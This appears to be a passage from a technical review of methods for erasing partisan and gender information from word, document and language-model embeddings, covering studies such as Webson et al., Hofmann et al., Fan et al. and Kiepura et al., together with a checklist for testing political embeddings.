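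Methods that target nonlinear information can reduce probes' accuracy at recovering gender almost to chance, but they also lose some of the words' meaning. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* tested three such methods on GloVe, and in the best configurations nonlinear probes then recovered gender with only 52% to 54% accuracy. With the method that best preserved meaning, 76% of the words in the half of the vocabulary nearest a given word stayed in that half, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with that method, and to about 0.57 with the other two.

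Kenna's adversarial training lowered the cluster score from 99.4% to 66% and the neighbour correlation from 0.884 to 0.431, much further than hard debiasing did on the same vectors. However, Kenna used a tiny corpus and reported no test of whether the vectors kept their meaning, which matters because random vectors would score even lower on both measures.

Recent progress has mostly been on vectors from language models. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT vectors of biographies to about 56%, near chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. They prove that their method would block every classifier under certain ideal conditions, but not that training reaches those conditions, so someone using it on political text would still need to run the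 probes.

### Removing one component after another

Removing one direction leaves much of the bias behind. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested the effect of removing more components, using GloVe, word2vec and FastText. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between gendered word pairs. The first component explained about 48% of the variation, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten over 93%. They then removed the first component, the first two, the first three and so on, and measured the vectors each time.

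Removing the first component reduced direct bias to nearly zero in all three embeddings, and it stayed there as more were removed. WEAT scores changed irregularly, sometimes rising with further removals, and the pattern differed between embeddings. When components were removed individually, only the first had much effect on direct bias, and none had a strong effect on WEAT.

The fall in direct bias is less informative than the WEAT result, which the method does not guarantee. Kresin and colleagues don't specify how they chose the gender direction for the direct bias score. If they used the first principal component, removing that component must bring the score to zero.

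They measured damage in two ways. Mean vector displacement is the average distance that the N words move:

MVD = (1/N) Σ ‖v − v′‖

Neighbour stability is the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that stay the same:

NS(w) = |neighbours before ∩ neighbours after| / k

Displacement rose steadily with each removal, and neighbour stability declined overall. The rise in displacement was guaranteed, because removing components uᵢ moves each word vector v by √Σ(v · uᵢ)², and every new component adds a square to the sum. Neighbour stability is better evidence of damage, though a comparison with random directions would show whether removing gender components is especially damaging.

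Political pairs are usually less well matched than "he" and "she", so their first component may well explain less than 48% of the variation. A researcher might then remove more components, which would do more damage to the embedding and might not shrink the associations that WEAT measures.

### A checklist for political embeddings

It makes sense to run every test on the original vectors, the debiased vectors, and vectors with the same number of random directions removed, because each score is hard to interpret without the other two.

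1. Compute the axis score, meaning direct bias along the axis used for removal. It should be close to zero for the neutralised words. If it isn't, there is probably a mistake in the code, but a good score says nothing about other directions.
2. Build another political axis from held-out seed words, preferably from somebody else's list, and repeat direct bias and WEAT. If the removal used party names, this axis could use rival names for policies. A large score here means that the removal was specific to its own seed words.
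3. Correlate each word's original lean with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that leaned right. Repeat this within topics, so that "chemist" isn't penalised for being near chemistry.
4. Cluster the most partisan words with k-means and compare the result with the topic-only guess as well as with chance. A low score doesn't rule out smaller traces, because k-means may have found some other large division, such as common and rare words.
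5. Train a linear probe on some of the words and test it on others that played no part in fitting the removal. Keep related forms such as "immigrant" and "immigrants" on the same side of the split, or the probe can succeed by recognising near-duplicates.
6. Train several nonlinear probes on the finished vectors, including at least one neural network and one support vector machine. Report the most successful, since one success is enough to show that the information is still there.
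7. Measure the damage to meaning with neighbour stability and human similarity ratings, and check that "Republican" and "Democrat" still have different vectors if the application needs to distinguish them. Similarity ratings alone can miss problems. Ding and colleagues found them almost unchanged after hard debiasing, but a part-of-speech tagger trained on the original vectors did noticeably worse when given the debiased ones.

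## Tests on political language: how much partisanship survives removal

Few researchers have removed partisanship from word vectors and then checked how much was left. Webson and colleagues have made the fullest attempt so far, with an adversarial system that splits each word's vector into a denotation vector and a connotation vector. The denotation vectors are meant to be free of partisanship, but they lost either most of it or none of it, depending on the corpus and the test.

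### Party among a word's neighbours

Webson and colleagues built four versions of the system. Three used speeches in Congress from 1981 to 2011. They started with Reagan's presidency because they regard it as the last party realignment, after which party language should be fairly consistent. The fourth version used political articles from 383 news outlets, with five labels from left to right. The finer distinctions often reflected a single publisher. For example, many foreign-policy phrases counted as centre-right only because the magazine *Foreign Affairs* was labelled centre-right. Webson and colleagues therefore merged the labels into left, centre and right.

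The main measure resembles the neighbour test that Gonen and Goldberg used for gender. It is the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that have the same political label as the word. A word's label is the party that uses it most, or the leaning of the outlets that use it most. If "tax code" is mostly a Republican phrase and so are seven of its ten neighbours, it scores 0.7.

They ran this on 500 random words from each corpus and on a set of highly partisan words, those with more than 70% of their uses from one side. They chose their models on half of the partisan words and tested them on the other half, so the scores don't just reflect tuning. The "partisan" label depends only on how often each side uses a word, so the congressional list includes "gorge" and "joliet", a city in Illinois, as well as "oil companies" and "freedom of speech".

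In the table, the first number in each pair is for the original vectors and the second is for the denotation vectors:

| Version | Sentences | What represented denotation in training | Partisan words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, bills | 381,847 | 1,029 bill titles | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| Congress, topics | 381,847 | 41 policy topics | 0.76 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.63 |
| Congress, no denotation labels | 5,686,864 | Neighbouring words | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.64 |
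| News, no denotation labels | 3,209,933 | Neighbouring words | 0.66 → 0.40 | 0.60 → 0.39 |

The congressional and news scores have different chance levels. With an evenly divided vocabulary, a word whose neighbours had nothing to do with partisanship would score 0.5 when there are two parties and about 0.33 when there are three leanings. The partisan words lost 42% of their above-chance clustering in the congressional version with bill titles, 65% in the congressional version with topics and 80% in the news version.

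These percentages are rough because the labels may not divide the vocabulary evenly. If centrist outlets were the main users of only a tenth of the words, and left and right outlets split the rest equally, the floor for a left- or right-leaning word would be 0.45, which is above the news score of 0.40.

The vectors trained with denotation labels also grouped words better by subject. In the topic version, the share of a partisan word's neighbours with the same policy topic rose from 0.35 to 0.53. This is some evidence that the system did not balance the parties by scattering words at random, which would have been easy. But it had trained on those topics, so some improvement was to be expected.

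The third version's lack of movement is harder to explain. Webson and colleagues find it understandable because that version had no denotation labels, but the news version had none either and moved the most. The speeches did contain party information, since the third version's connotation vectors had same-party neighbours 99% of the time. The news vectors already clustered more visibly by ideology, which may have given the adversary more to remove. A method that works on one political corpus can evidently have no effect on another.

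### How deep a probe has to be

A classifier can sometimes work out a word's party from its vector even when the word's neighbours are politically mixed. The study's most important result may therefore be that, after removal with single-layer probes, a four-layer probe could still predict the labels as well as before.

A shallow probe can miss information that isn't arranged in a simple way. Suppose one coordinate is −2 or 2 in Democratic sentences and −1 or 1 in Republican ones. Both averages are zero, so the coordinate looks uninformative in a linear test, but its absolute value identifies the party. Real vectors can encode a label in far more complicated patterns, spread over hundreds of coordinates. An encoder trained against a weak probe can therefore defeat it by making the label's pattern too complicated for that probe, without removing the label.

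Webson and colleagues switched to four-layer probes, but a deeper network or a different kind of classifier might recover partisanship that a four-layer network can't. They report neighbour scores for the finished vectors but no accuracy for a new probe, so nobody knows how much partisanship a new classifier could recover from them.

Probes also differ in ways other than depth. Simai and colleagues tried to recover gender and race from their erased vectors using several kinds of classifier. On one dataset, a four-layer network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, barely above the 50.1% from always guessing the larger group. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no layers and copies the label of similar examples, reached 57.3%.

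### Rival names for the same thing

Webson and colleagues also tested pairs of phrases that refer to the same thing but suit different parties. Most came from *The New American Lexicon*, a leaked 2006 report in which the Republican consultant Frank Luntz recommended wording on the basis of focus groups. If the separation works, the denotation vectors of each pair should become more similar. These are the cosines before and after for the five pairs that all four versions contain:

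| Pair | Congress, bills | Congress, topics | Congress, no labels | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| estate tax / death tax | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| undocumented workers / illegal aliens | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.72 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| public option / government-run | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.94 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| capitalism / free market | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.79 → 0.93 | 0.85 → 0.78 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
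| foreign trade / international trade | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.96 |

"Estate tax" and "death tax" behaved roughly as hoped, but "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", the pair in the paper's title, moved apart in the topic version, the best congressional version on the neighbour measure. Speakers may use the two phrases in debates on different policy topics, which would lead a system that learns denotation from topics to separate them.

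Webson and colleagues count four of the five pairs as moving in the right direction in each of the two smaller congressional versions, 5 of 13 in the large one, and 10 of 11 in the news version. The average change in the news version was only about 0.01, and three of the ten changes counted as successes round to zero. The original cosines there were already between 0.89 and 0.99, which left little room for improvement. It would help to know whether unrelated pairs also moved closer together, because a system that made all its vectors more similar would pass the test without learning anything about euphemisms.

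The neighbour scores and the euphemism results also come from different training runs. For the euphemisms, Webson and colleagues used a learning rate a hundred times smaller, which presumably disturbed the original vectors less. No single set of vectors produced both the 80% reduction in clustering and the well-preserved pairs.

### Balanced results that are less relevant

The search experiment had the clearest practical benefit and drawback. Webson and colleagues took partisan neighbours, such as phrases that right-leaning outlets use, for each of 12 election issues in a Gallup poll. They entered these into Bing's autosuggest to get realistic searches. After removing unsuitable ones, they had 216 left-leaning and 194 right-leaning queries, including "anti-choice zealots" and "safe spaces and snowflakes".

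For each query, a keyword method picked 5,000 candidate articles and a neural model ranked them. Webson and colleagues trained the ranking model separately for each type of word vector, keeping the vectors fixed. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the top hundred articles were split among sources of different political leanings, with zero meaning equal shares. With denotation vectors, the coefficient fell from 0.207 to 0.080 for right-leaning queries, but only from 0.215 to 0.160 for left-leaning ones.

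To check relevance, the researchers took ten queries, shuffled together the top ten results from each system, and judged each result by hand without knowing which system had produced it. Of the 100 results from each system, 78 were relevant with the original vectors and 37 with the denotation vectors. Ten queries is a very small sample, but it is hard to attribute a gap of 41 results to an unlucky choice of queries.

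The loss of relevance may also explain part of the balance. If the 5,000 candidates came from a fairly even mix of outlets, ranking them at random would also return balanced results. The connotation vectors provide some evidence for this. They should have made the results more partisan, but their Gini coefficients were 0.147 for left-leaning queries and 0.153 for right-leaning ones, both more balanced than with the original vectors. Their precision was also lower, at 0.64. So removing party can't account for all of the balance. A fairer test would compare systems at the same precision, or add random noise to the original vectors until their precision fell to 0.37 and then measure the balance of the results.

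Guo and colleagues found a similar trade when they used adversarial training to find tweets about immigration and gun control. They measured lean with a log odds ratio, which compares the odds that a retrieved tweet came from a Clinton follower with the same odds among the tweets left behind. Zero means no lean. These are some of their results for gun control:

| Text model | Training examples | Lean of retrieved tweets | Share relevant |
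|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | From Clinton-leaning search terms | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.31 |
| ELMo | From Clinton-leaning search terms | 0.84 → 0.35 | 0.77 → 0.66 |
| BERT | From Clinton-leaning search terms | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.87 |
| BERT | From all search terms | 0.62 → 0.23 | 0.83 → 0.79 |

ELMo also produces contextual embeddings. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as little or none. That fits BERT but not GloVe, where more than half of the relevant results disappeared and the lean hardly changed. Each relevance figure comes from 100 tweets, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

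Zero may also be the wrong target for the lean. The tweets that matched the experts' full list of gun control terms had a log odds ratio of 0.61. If Clinton's followers did tweet more about gun control, a representative sample would lean their way, and forcing the lean to zero would make the sample less accurate. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on search results but didn't test whether a new classifier could still use the adversarially trained vectors to tell the two groups apart, so their study doesn't show how much partisan information remained in the vectors.

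### The ideological subspace on Reddit

Hofmann and colleagues tried to find ideology in BERT's vectors rather than remove it. They used the overlap in users between forums instead of party labels. People tend to take part in several forums with similar politics, so forums that share many users should also frame issues similarly. Their data cover 108 political Reddit forums in 2013, rising to 412 in 2019, and about 1,000 political concepts for each year, such as "abortion" and "social security".

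For each year, the method works as follows:

1. Average BERT's vectors for each concept within each forum, which gives 768 numbers per concept and forum.
2. Rotate all these vectors with a matrix R. Rotation loses no information but can gather the useful part into a few coordinates.
3. Use the rotated vectors of one concept at a time to predict which forums are linked by shared users. A graph neural network, which combines each forum's vector with those of its neighbours in the network, makes the predictions.
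4. Penalise the network for every coordinate it uses, and keep only the coordinates that survive.

Training minimises

L = L_links + λ₁ ‖RRᵀ − I‖² + λ₂ Σ ‖w_j‖

where L_links is the prediction error, the second term keeps R close to a rotation, and w_j holds the network's weights for coordinate j. The last term adds up lengths instead of squared lengths, so it tends to set all the weights for a coordinate to exactly zero, which drops that coordinate altogether.

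The surviving coordinates, which Hofmann and colleagues call the ideological subspace, predicted links between forums almost as well as all 768 coordinates did. They scored 0.692 on average, compared with 0.698 for the full set, where 0.5 is chance.

They then trained linear classifiers to tell whether a concept's vector came from a socialist forum or a conservative one. They did this with the subspace alone, with everything outside it, and with the full vectors:

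| Year | Coordinates in subspace | Accuracy, subspace | Accuracy, outside | Accuracy, full vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 17 | 94.6% | 70.0% | 88.7% |
| 2014 | 17 | 95.4% | 75.0% | 84.2% |
| 2015 | 17 | 92.5% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| 2016 | 13 | 90.4% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| 2017 | 6 | 78.3% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| 2018 | 19 | 62.5% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 2019 | 6 | 62.1% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Average | | 82.3% | 75.5% | 82.9% |

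Removing the ideological subspace worked poorly. Taking away the whole subspace lowered average accuracy only from 82.9% to 75.5%, while guessing would give about 50%. In 2019, the vectors without the subspace did as well as the full ones.

More partisan information probably remains outside the subspace than 75.5% suggests. The full vectors include the subspace, so they contain at least as much information, yet classifiers trained on them scored lower in every year up to 2016. Each classifier seems to have had only about 720 training examples of 768 numbers each, which makes overfitting easy. The classifiers trained on the vectors outside the subspace had the same problem, and more data or a nonlinear probe might well have produced better scores.

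But this test is unfair because the method was not designed for removal. The penalty in the last step favors the smallest set of coordinates that predicts the links. If two coordinates contain the same political information, the network can keep one and drop the other, which leaves that information outside the subspace as well. Removing partisanship requires finding every such copy. Iterative nullspace projection, for example, repeats the search until its classifiers fail. The size of a subspace that is enough for detecting ideology is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions one would have to delete to remove it.

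The network of shared users also differs from a left-right label. Accuracy within the subspace fell from above 90% in 2016 to about 62% in 2018 and 2019. When Hofmann and colleagues instead plotted a pro-Trump forum and an anti-Trump forum, the two separated within the subspace after 2016. They conclude that the main division among Reddit's political forums had changed from left versus right to supporters versus opponents of Trump. A classifier could still find the old division in the full vectors about as well as before.

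This matters for anyone who removes a political direction and then keeps using the vectors. A direction estimated from socialists and conservatives in 2014 might miss much of what divided users of the same website in 2018. Someone who estimated the main political division in 2018 could remove the dispute over Trump and leave most of the difference between left and right in the vectors. Gender directions presumably change more slowly.

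Hofmann and colleagues also used 972 pairs of opposites to examine what the subspace contains. The pairs most strongly represented in it included "autocratic" and "democratic", "biased" and "impartial", and "useful" and "useless". "North" and "south" and "first" and "second" were among the weakest. The strongest hundred pairs were, on average, less concrete and more related to morality than the weakest hundred. Deleting the subspace would therefore probably damage much ordinary evaluative language, including words that a search engine or classifier needs for reasons unrelated to party.

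### Separating polarity from meaning in tweets

A third approach separates partisanship from meaning during training. In *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained word vectors in which one number represents political polarity, negative for liberal and positive for conservative, and all the others represent meaning. Their goal was to measure polarity, and they tried to make the rest of the vector neutral mainly to improve the polarity scores.

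Their system does three things at once. It predicts neighbouring words, as word2vec does. It predicts the party of a tweet's author from a weighted average of the polarity numbers of the nouns, noun phrases and hashtags in the tweet. If a tweet has one hashtag with polarity −2 and weight 0.8, and one noun with polarity 1 and weight 0.2, the tweet scores −1.4 and counts as liberal. Finally, an adversary with two layers tries to predict the party from the meaning part alone, and the system trains to make it fail. The quantity to minimise is

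L_context + L_party − 0.1 × L_adversary

The training data were about a million tweets by American politicians.

Xiao and colleagues then tested for leakage. They discarded the polarity number, trained a new classifier on the supposedly neutral part, and used it to predict party. They tested it on new tweets by the same politicians and on accounts of ordinary users who had stated their party:

| Vectors | Politicians' accounts | Other users' accounts | Other users' single tweets |
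|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skip-gram | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.0% |
| Meaning part, trained without the adversary | 89.9% | 66.2% | 58.1% |
| Meaning part, trained with the adversary | 81.1% | 65.5% | 57.6% |

For politicians, the adversary lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points, but most of that drop only offset partisanship that the system itself had added. Without the adversary, setting aside a number for polarity made the rest of the vector more partisan than ordinary skip-gram vectors. The complete system's accuracy was 2.8 points lower than skip-gram's. In a related test on politicians' accounts, skip-gram's accuracy varied by about 1.1 points from run to run, so the improvement is small even if it is real. The system brought no improvement for other users.

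The polarity number identified 99.3% of the politicians' accounts correctly, yet nearly all of the original partisanship remained elsewhere in the vector. Giving partisanship its own coordinate doesn't necessarily remove it from the others.

The 81.1% is accuracy on whole accounts. Each account's result combines many tweets, so a trace of partisanship too weak to classify one tweet can still reveal the account's party. The classifier had also trained on other tweets by the same politicians, so it may have partly learned to recognise individual authors by their favourite subjects and home states, rather than what Republicans or Democrats have in common. That could be one reason why accuracy was so much lower for ordinary users, who were not in the training data, although they also write differently from politicians.

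The test's one good feature is that it used a new classifier, trained on the finished vectors. However, this classifier had the same two-layer design as the adversary. Given Webson and colleagues' experience with shallow probes, it would be better to try a deeper network and other kinds of classifier before accepting even the small reduction.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that using the adversary to force the meaning part to be neutral also made it harder to preserve accurate meanings. In their plots, related hashtags such as "#familiesbelongtogether" and "#keepfamiliestogether" were closer together without the adversary.

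Part of what the system removed probably wasn't ideology. The most conservative items included "#va10", "#ia03" and "#wa04", which are the names of electoral districts. Some of the tweets with "#va10" were about a forum that a local Republican party had organised. This association is useful for predicting party, but a researcher who wants neutral vectors for studying elections has little reason to treat a district's name as right-wing.

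### Later attempts

Recent work has added few direct tests. Papers on newer erasure methods, including *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, mostly test them on gender and race. Fan and colleagues used political documents, but they erased each document's source, not its party. *Filtering Context Mitigates Scarcity and Selection Bias in Political Ideology Prediction* (2023) separates a document's neutral context from its ideological position, but it discards the context and keeps the position in order to predict ideology.

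In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) shifted the political bias of a document embedding model that finds texts for language models to use. The model's top results for political questions originally scored −0.43 on a scale from −1 (entirely liberal) to 1 (entirely conservative). Further training on examples that favoured conservative documents could move the score to zero or above. The versions that made the language models' final answers balanced scored between 0.481 and 0.526 on a standard measure of search quality, compared with 0.526 for the original. The researchers also tried projection, but further training preserved search quality better.

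This loss is much smaller than the one Webson and colleagues had, though the two studies measured quality on different tasks. The correction is also different, because it changes only how partisanship affects the ranking. The partisanship is still in the vectors, since a model has to represent the difference between liberal and conservative documents to favour the conservative ones. That may be enough for a search engine, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants vectors from which nobody can infer a writer's politics.

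The most recent direct attempt at removal, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), uses the internal vectors of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a linear probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found a direction that ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 94% of the time. She then subtracted the vectors' component along that direction while the model completed 150 political prompts.

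The results were uneven. A prompt about Bernie Sanders produced a plain description of his job. But the model still continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and predicted a public health crisis if Congress repealed Obamacare. Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. The lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may rebuild what the intervention removed. She gives examples but does not report how many of the 150 completions became neutral.

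Her measurements support the second explanation. The direction between the average Republican tweet and the average Democratic one ranked pairs correctly only 71.5% of the time, so it can't be the same as the probe's direction. Subtracting the probe's direction therefore leaves the two party averages different. *LEACE* proves that when the averages differ, some linear classifier can predict party better than a constant guess, so party can still be predicted at the layer where the removal took place. Erasing the covariance with party would have made the averages equal, although nonlinear traces could remain.

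The problem that Webson and colleagues tried to fix in 2020 is still present in current search models. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), Tang, Deas and colleagues wrote 3,723 pairs of queries with the help of a language model. Both queries in a pair were about the same aspect of the same news story, but one leaned left and the other right. All five embedding models they tested, and a keyword method, returned articles that leaned slightly towards the query's side.

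The effect was small, amounting to one left-leaning article in the top ten results being replaced by a right-leaning one for every four to nine pairs of queries. It mostly remained when Tang and colleagues controlled for how partisan the individual words in each query were. Linear probes could also recover a query's lean from the vectors of the four openly available models, with an F-score of about 85%. Tang and colleagues think a solution probably requires changing the vectors themselves, which they leave to future work.

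## Erasure in document embeddings and language models, and its effect on later tasks

Much of the software that searches or sorts text now uses document embeddings or language model activations instead of a table of word vectors. Activations are the vectors a model computes internally as it processes a text. One reason for the change is that averages of static word vectors ignore word order, so "the bill protects workers from unions" and "the bill protects unions from workers" get the same vector. Newer document models start from a language model and then train on hundreds of millions of pairs of related texts. This training moves the vectors of paired texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

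Methods that remove a direction from word embeddings also work on the vectors from document embeddings and language models. Their main weaknesses remain, since they leave nonlinear traces of what they remove and lose some meaning. Labels are easier to get for documents than for words, because a speech can be labelled with its speaker's party. But researchers can no longer make exceptions for particular words. With word embeddings, they can neutralise "budget" and leave "Republican" unchanged. A document vector combines the two words, so any change to it affects both.

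### Erasing where a document came from

The best evidence that erasure helps later tasks concerns a document's source or language, not its politics. Fan and colleagues give the example of a political scientist who wants to group senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills by subject. When they clustered these texts, some clusters were mostly tweets and others mostly bills. They attribute this partly to training, because document models often learn from one source at a time. The models therefore get little training in comparing texts across sources and may place each source in its own region of the embedding space.

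A shared source can then outweigh a shared subject. Suppose that, based on content alone, a bill on immigration has a dot product of 0.5 with a tweet on immigration and 0.3 with a bill on farming. If coming from the same source adds 0.3 to the dot product of the two bills, the farming bill scores 0.6 and looks more similar to the immigration bill than the tweet does.

Fan and colleagues used LEACE to erase the source or language from the vectors of ten embedding models. For clustering, they took bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles that the Comparative Agendas Project had sorted into 21 policy topics. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. For search, they measured recall at rank one, the share of searches in which the top result is the matching document, such as the Italian summary of the same Swiss court decision.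 These are some of their results:

| Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering bills and newspapers (purity) | GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Clustering bills and newspapers (purity) | E5-large | 0.224 | 0.373 |
| Clustering orders and newspapers (purity) | E5-small | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| Matching LexisNexis and Wikipedia case summaries (recall) | E5-small | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| Matching German and Italian case summaries (recall) | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
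| Matching German and Italian case summaries (recall) | Nomic-v2 | 0.600 | 0.765 |
| Matching German and Italian case summaries (recall) | MiniLM | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Clustering improved for all ten models and every combination of sources, sometimes by very little. Even at the best purity, 0.549, about 45% of the documents were still in a cluster where another topic was more common.

The rise from 0.18 to 0.83 is the largest in the multilingual tests, and it comes from a model that could already represent both languages well. MiniLM, a small model trained mainly on English, encoded little information about Italian that erasure could reveal.

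In the search tests, Fan and colleagues fitted the erasure on the same documents they then searched, which could have inflated the results. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the erasure on documents not used to fit it. With E5-small, erasure still raised recall at rank one between German and Italian summaries from 0.05 to 0.65.

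Erasure also did little damage when Fan and colleagues applied transformations fitted on policy texts or American case summaries to five unrelated legal search tasks. The largest loss was 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasure did not help with a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues suggest first merging similar outlets into broader groups. Erasing the outlet from partisan news might have the same problem.

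### When the label is tied to the subject

These conditions favoured erasure. Every Swiss decision in the data exists in several languages, so the language of a summary does not indicate its subject. Source and subject are also nearly unrelated in the policy texts. When Kiepura and colleagues rebuilt that collection, they took at most 64 documents per topic from each source and got almost the same number of documents.

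Parties don't divide their attention so evenly, and LEACE can then distort what an embedding records about a speech's subject. In an invented example, three quarters of Democratic speeches are about the climate and one quarter about the border, while Republican speeches have the opposite split. The first coordinate of each embedding is 1 for climate and −1 for border, and the second is 1 for Democrats and −1 for Republicans. LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero and subtracts from the first the part that party predicts, which is 0.5 for Democrats and −0.5 for Republicans.

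| Speech | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic, climate | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Republican, climate | (1, −1) | (1.5, 0) |
| Democratic, border | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 0) |
| Republican, border | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, 0) |

The party averages are now equal, as LEACE guarantees. But the Democratic climate speech is equally far from the Republican border speech and the Republican climate speech. If the split were 90 to 10 instead of 75 to 25, the four speeches would end up at 0.2, 1.8, −1.8 and −0.2. The Democratic climate speech would then be closer to the Republican border speech than to the Republican climate speech.

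Setting only the second coordinate to zero would have kept the subjects intact, but anyone could then have guessed the party from the subject with 75% accuracy. No method can both keep the subjects intact and hide the party, because the subject is itself evidence of the party. A researcher who cares more about the subjects could fit the erasure on a sample in which both parties have the same mix of subjects. In the example, that would remove only the party coordinate.

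Fan and colleagues' mathematical argument for erasure assumes that content and source are uncorrelated, and Kiepura and colleagues say they didn't study such correlations. Both studies are therefore weak evidence about how useful political vectors would be after party information is erased.

### Better search while the label remains

Kiepura and colleagues measured how much information about the erased label remained in the vectors, as well as how useful the vectors were. They trained a new linear probe and a new neural network probe with two hidden layers on the erased vectors of documents held out from the fitting. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. For two labels, AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random document with a given label above a random document without it.

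The table gives their results for LEACE with the true labels and the E5-small model. The last column is the share of searches that returned the matching document in the top ten results.

| Documents | Erased label | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe after erasure | Match in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries | German or French | 0.999 → 0.600 | 0.961 | 0.324 → 0.964 |
| Swiss court summaries | German, French or Italian | 0.999 → 0.577 | 0.923 | 0.492 → 0.969 |
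| Swiss laws | German, French or Italian | 1.000 → 0.644 | 0.958 | 0.784 → 0.981 |
| US Supreme Court summaries | One of three sources | 0.999 → 0.615 | 0.880 | 0.626 → 0.800 |

In the first row, the search failure rate fell from two in three to almost zero, but a small neural network could still tell German from French nearly every time.

The two results are compatible because cosine similarity depends mostly on large differences between vectors, while a neural network can combine hundreds of small cues that hardly affect any single cosine. The gap between the average German and average French summary was one of the largest differences, and once it was gone, the remaining ones were mostly about the cases themselves. The small cues left behind may be harmless for a search engine, but they would matter to someone who wants to release political documents as vectors without revealing the authors'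 parties.

The linear probes stayed somewhat above 0.5 because LEACE's guarantee covers only the documents used for fitting. On those documents, the covariance with the label fell to a few millionths of its original size. A political study should therefore also report the result on new documents, preferably by new speakers.

Kiepura and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and applied LEACE to 32 of those directions. With three languages, this removed more of the label than ordinary LEACE but made the vectors less useful for finding matches. The nonlinear probe's AUC was 0.838, compared with 0.923 for ordinary LEACE, and the share of matches in the top ten was 0.916, compared with 0.969.

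Much of the extra suppression came from changing the vectors more. When Kiepura and colleagues removed the leading 18 to 23 principal components, enough to move the vectors equally far, the linear probes did even worse on average. The random-direction control for gender erasure led to a similar conclusion. These wider changes also lowered scores on unrelated legal searches by around 0.01 to 0.02.

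Some of these methods need no labels. Kiepura and colleagues grouped the vectors with k-means and used the cluster numbers as the labels to erase. On the trilingual Swiss texts, the clusters matched the languages so closely that the results were the same as with the true labels. On American case summaries with MiniLM, the clusters were almost unrelated to the source, and the linear AUC only fell from 0.986 to 0.950.

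This would be a risky way to remove party information, because unlabelled political speeches might well cluster by subject or period, and the method would then erase those instead. Checking what the clusters represent requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without.

### How slant reaches a classifier

A classifier can pick up political slant from its training examples even if the vectors it receives are unbiased. Guo and colleagues showed this with their detectors for tweets about gun control. The training tweets found with Clinton-leaning search terms had a log odds ratio of 2.08 (0 means no lean), compared with 0.82 to 0.94 for the tweets that the trained detectors selected.

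The detectors therefore reduced the slant but did not remove it. They could also be less accurate for one side than for the other. With GloVe vectors, 81% of the tweets retrieved from Clinton's followers were about gun control, compared with 59% of those from Trump's followers.

Collecting more varied search terms improved accuracy more than adversarial training did. Guo and colleagues trained each model in two ways, on one-sided terms with the adversary and on all the experts' terms without it. Models trained on all the terms found a larger share of relevant tweets in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of that advantage may come from having more training examples. Adding the adversary when training on all the terms didn't always help. For BERT on immigration, the lean rose from 0.40 to 0.47.

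Slant can also come from the people who label the examples. In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) audited their own model, which rates how positive or negative a Polish text is from 0 to 100. They gave it the names of well-known politicians alone, in neutral sentences and in political sentences. Names of politicians from the opposition Civic Coalition scored 5.8 points higher than those from the ruling United Right, after controlling for gender.

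The slant probably came from the 20 annotators who rated the training texts, although they were told to judge the text and not their own reaction to it. Neither public trust in the politicians nor the average rating of the training texts that mentioned them explained much of the slant. Fifteen annotators later answered a survey about their politics, and their answers were broadly consistent with the slant.

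As a test of this explanation, Plisiecki and colleagues deleted every training text that named one of the politicians and trained the model again. In a later study, Plisiecki (2026), in *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding*, went further and built a model that never receives the words. It gets an emotional score for each word and a diagram of the sentence's grammar, and has to rate the text from those. This is how much of the variation in scores party and gender explained:

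| Text | Original model | Politicians' texts deleted | Model without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 66.5% | 42.1% | 7.7% |
| Neutral sentences | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.5% |
| Political sentences | 66.2% | 10.4% | 10.3% |

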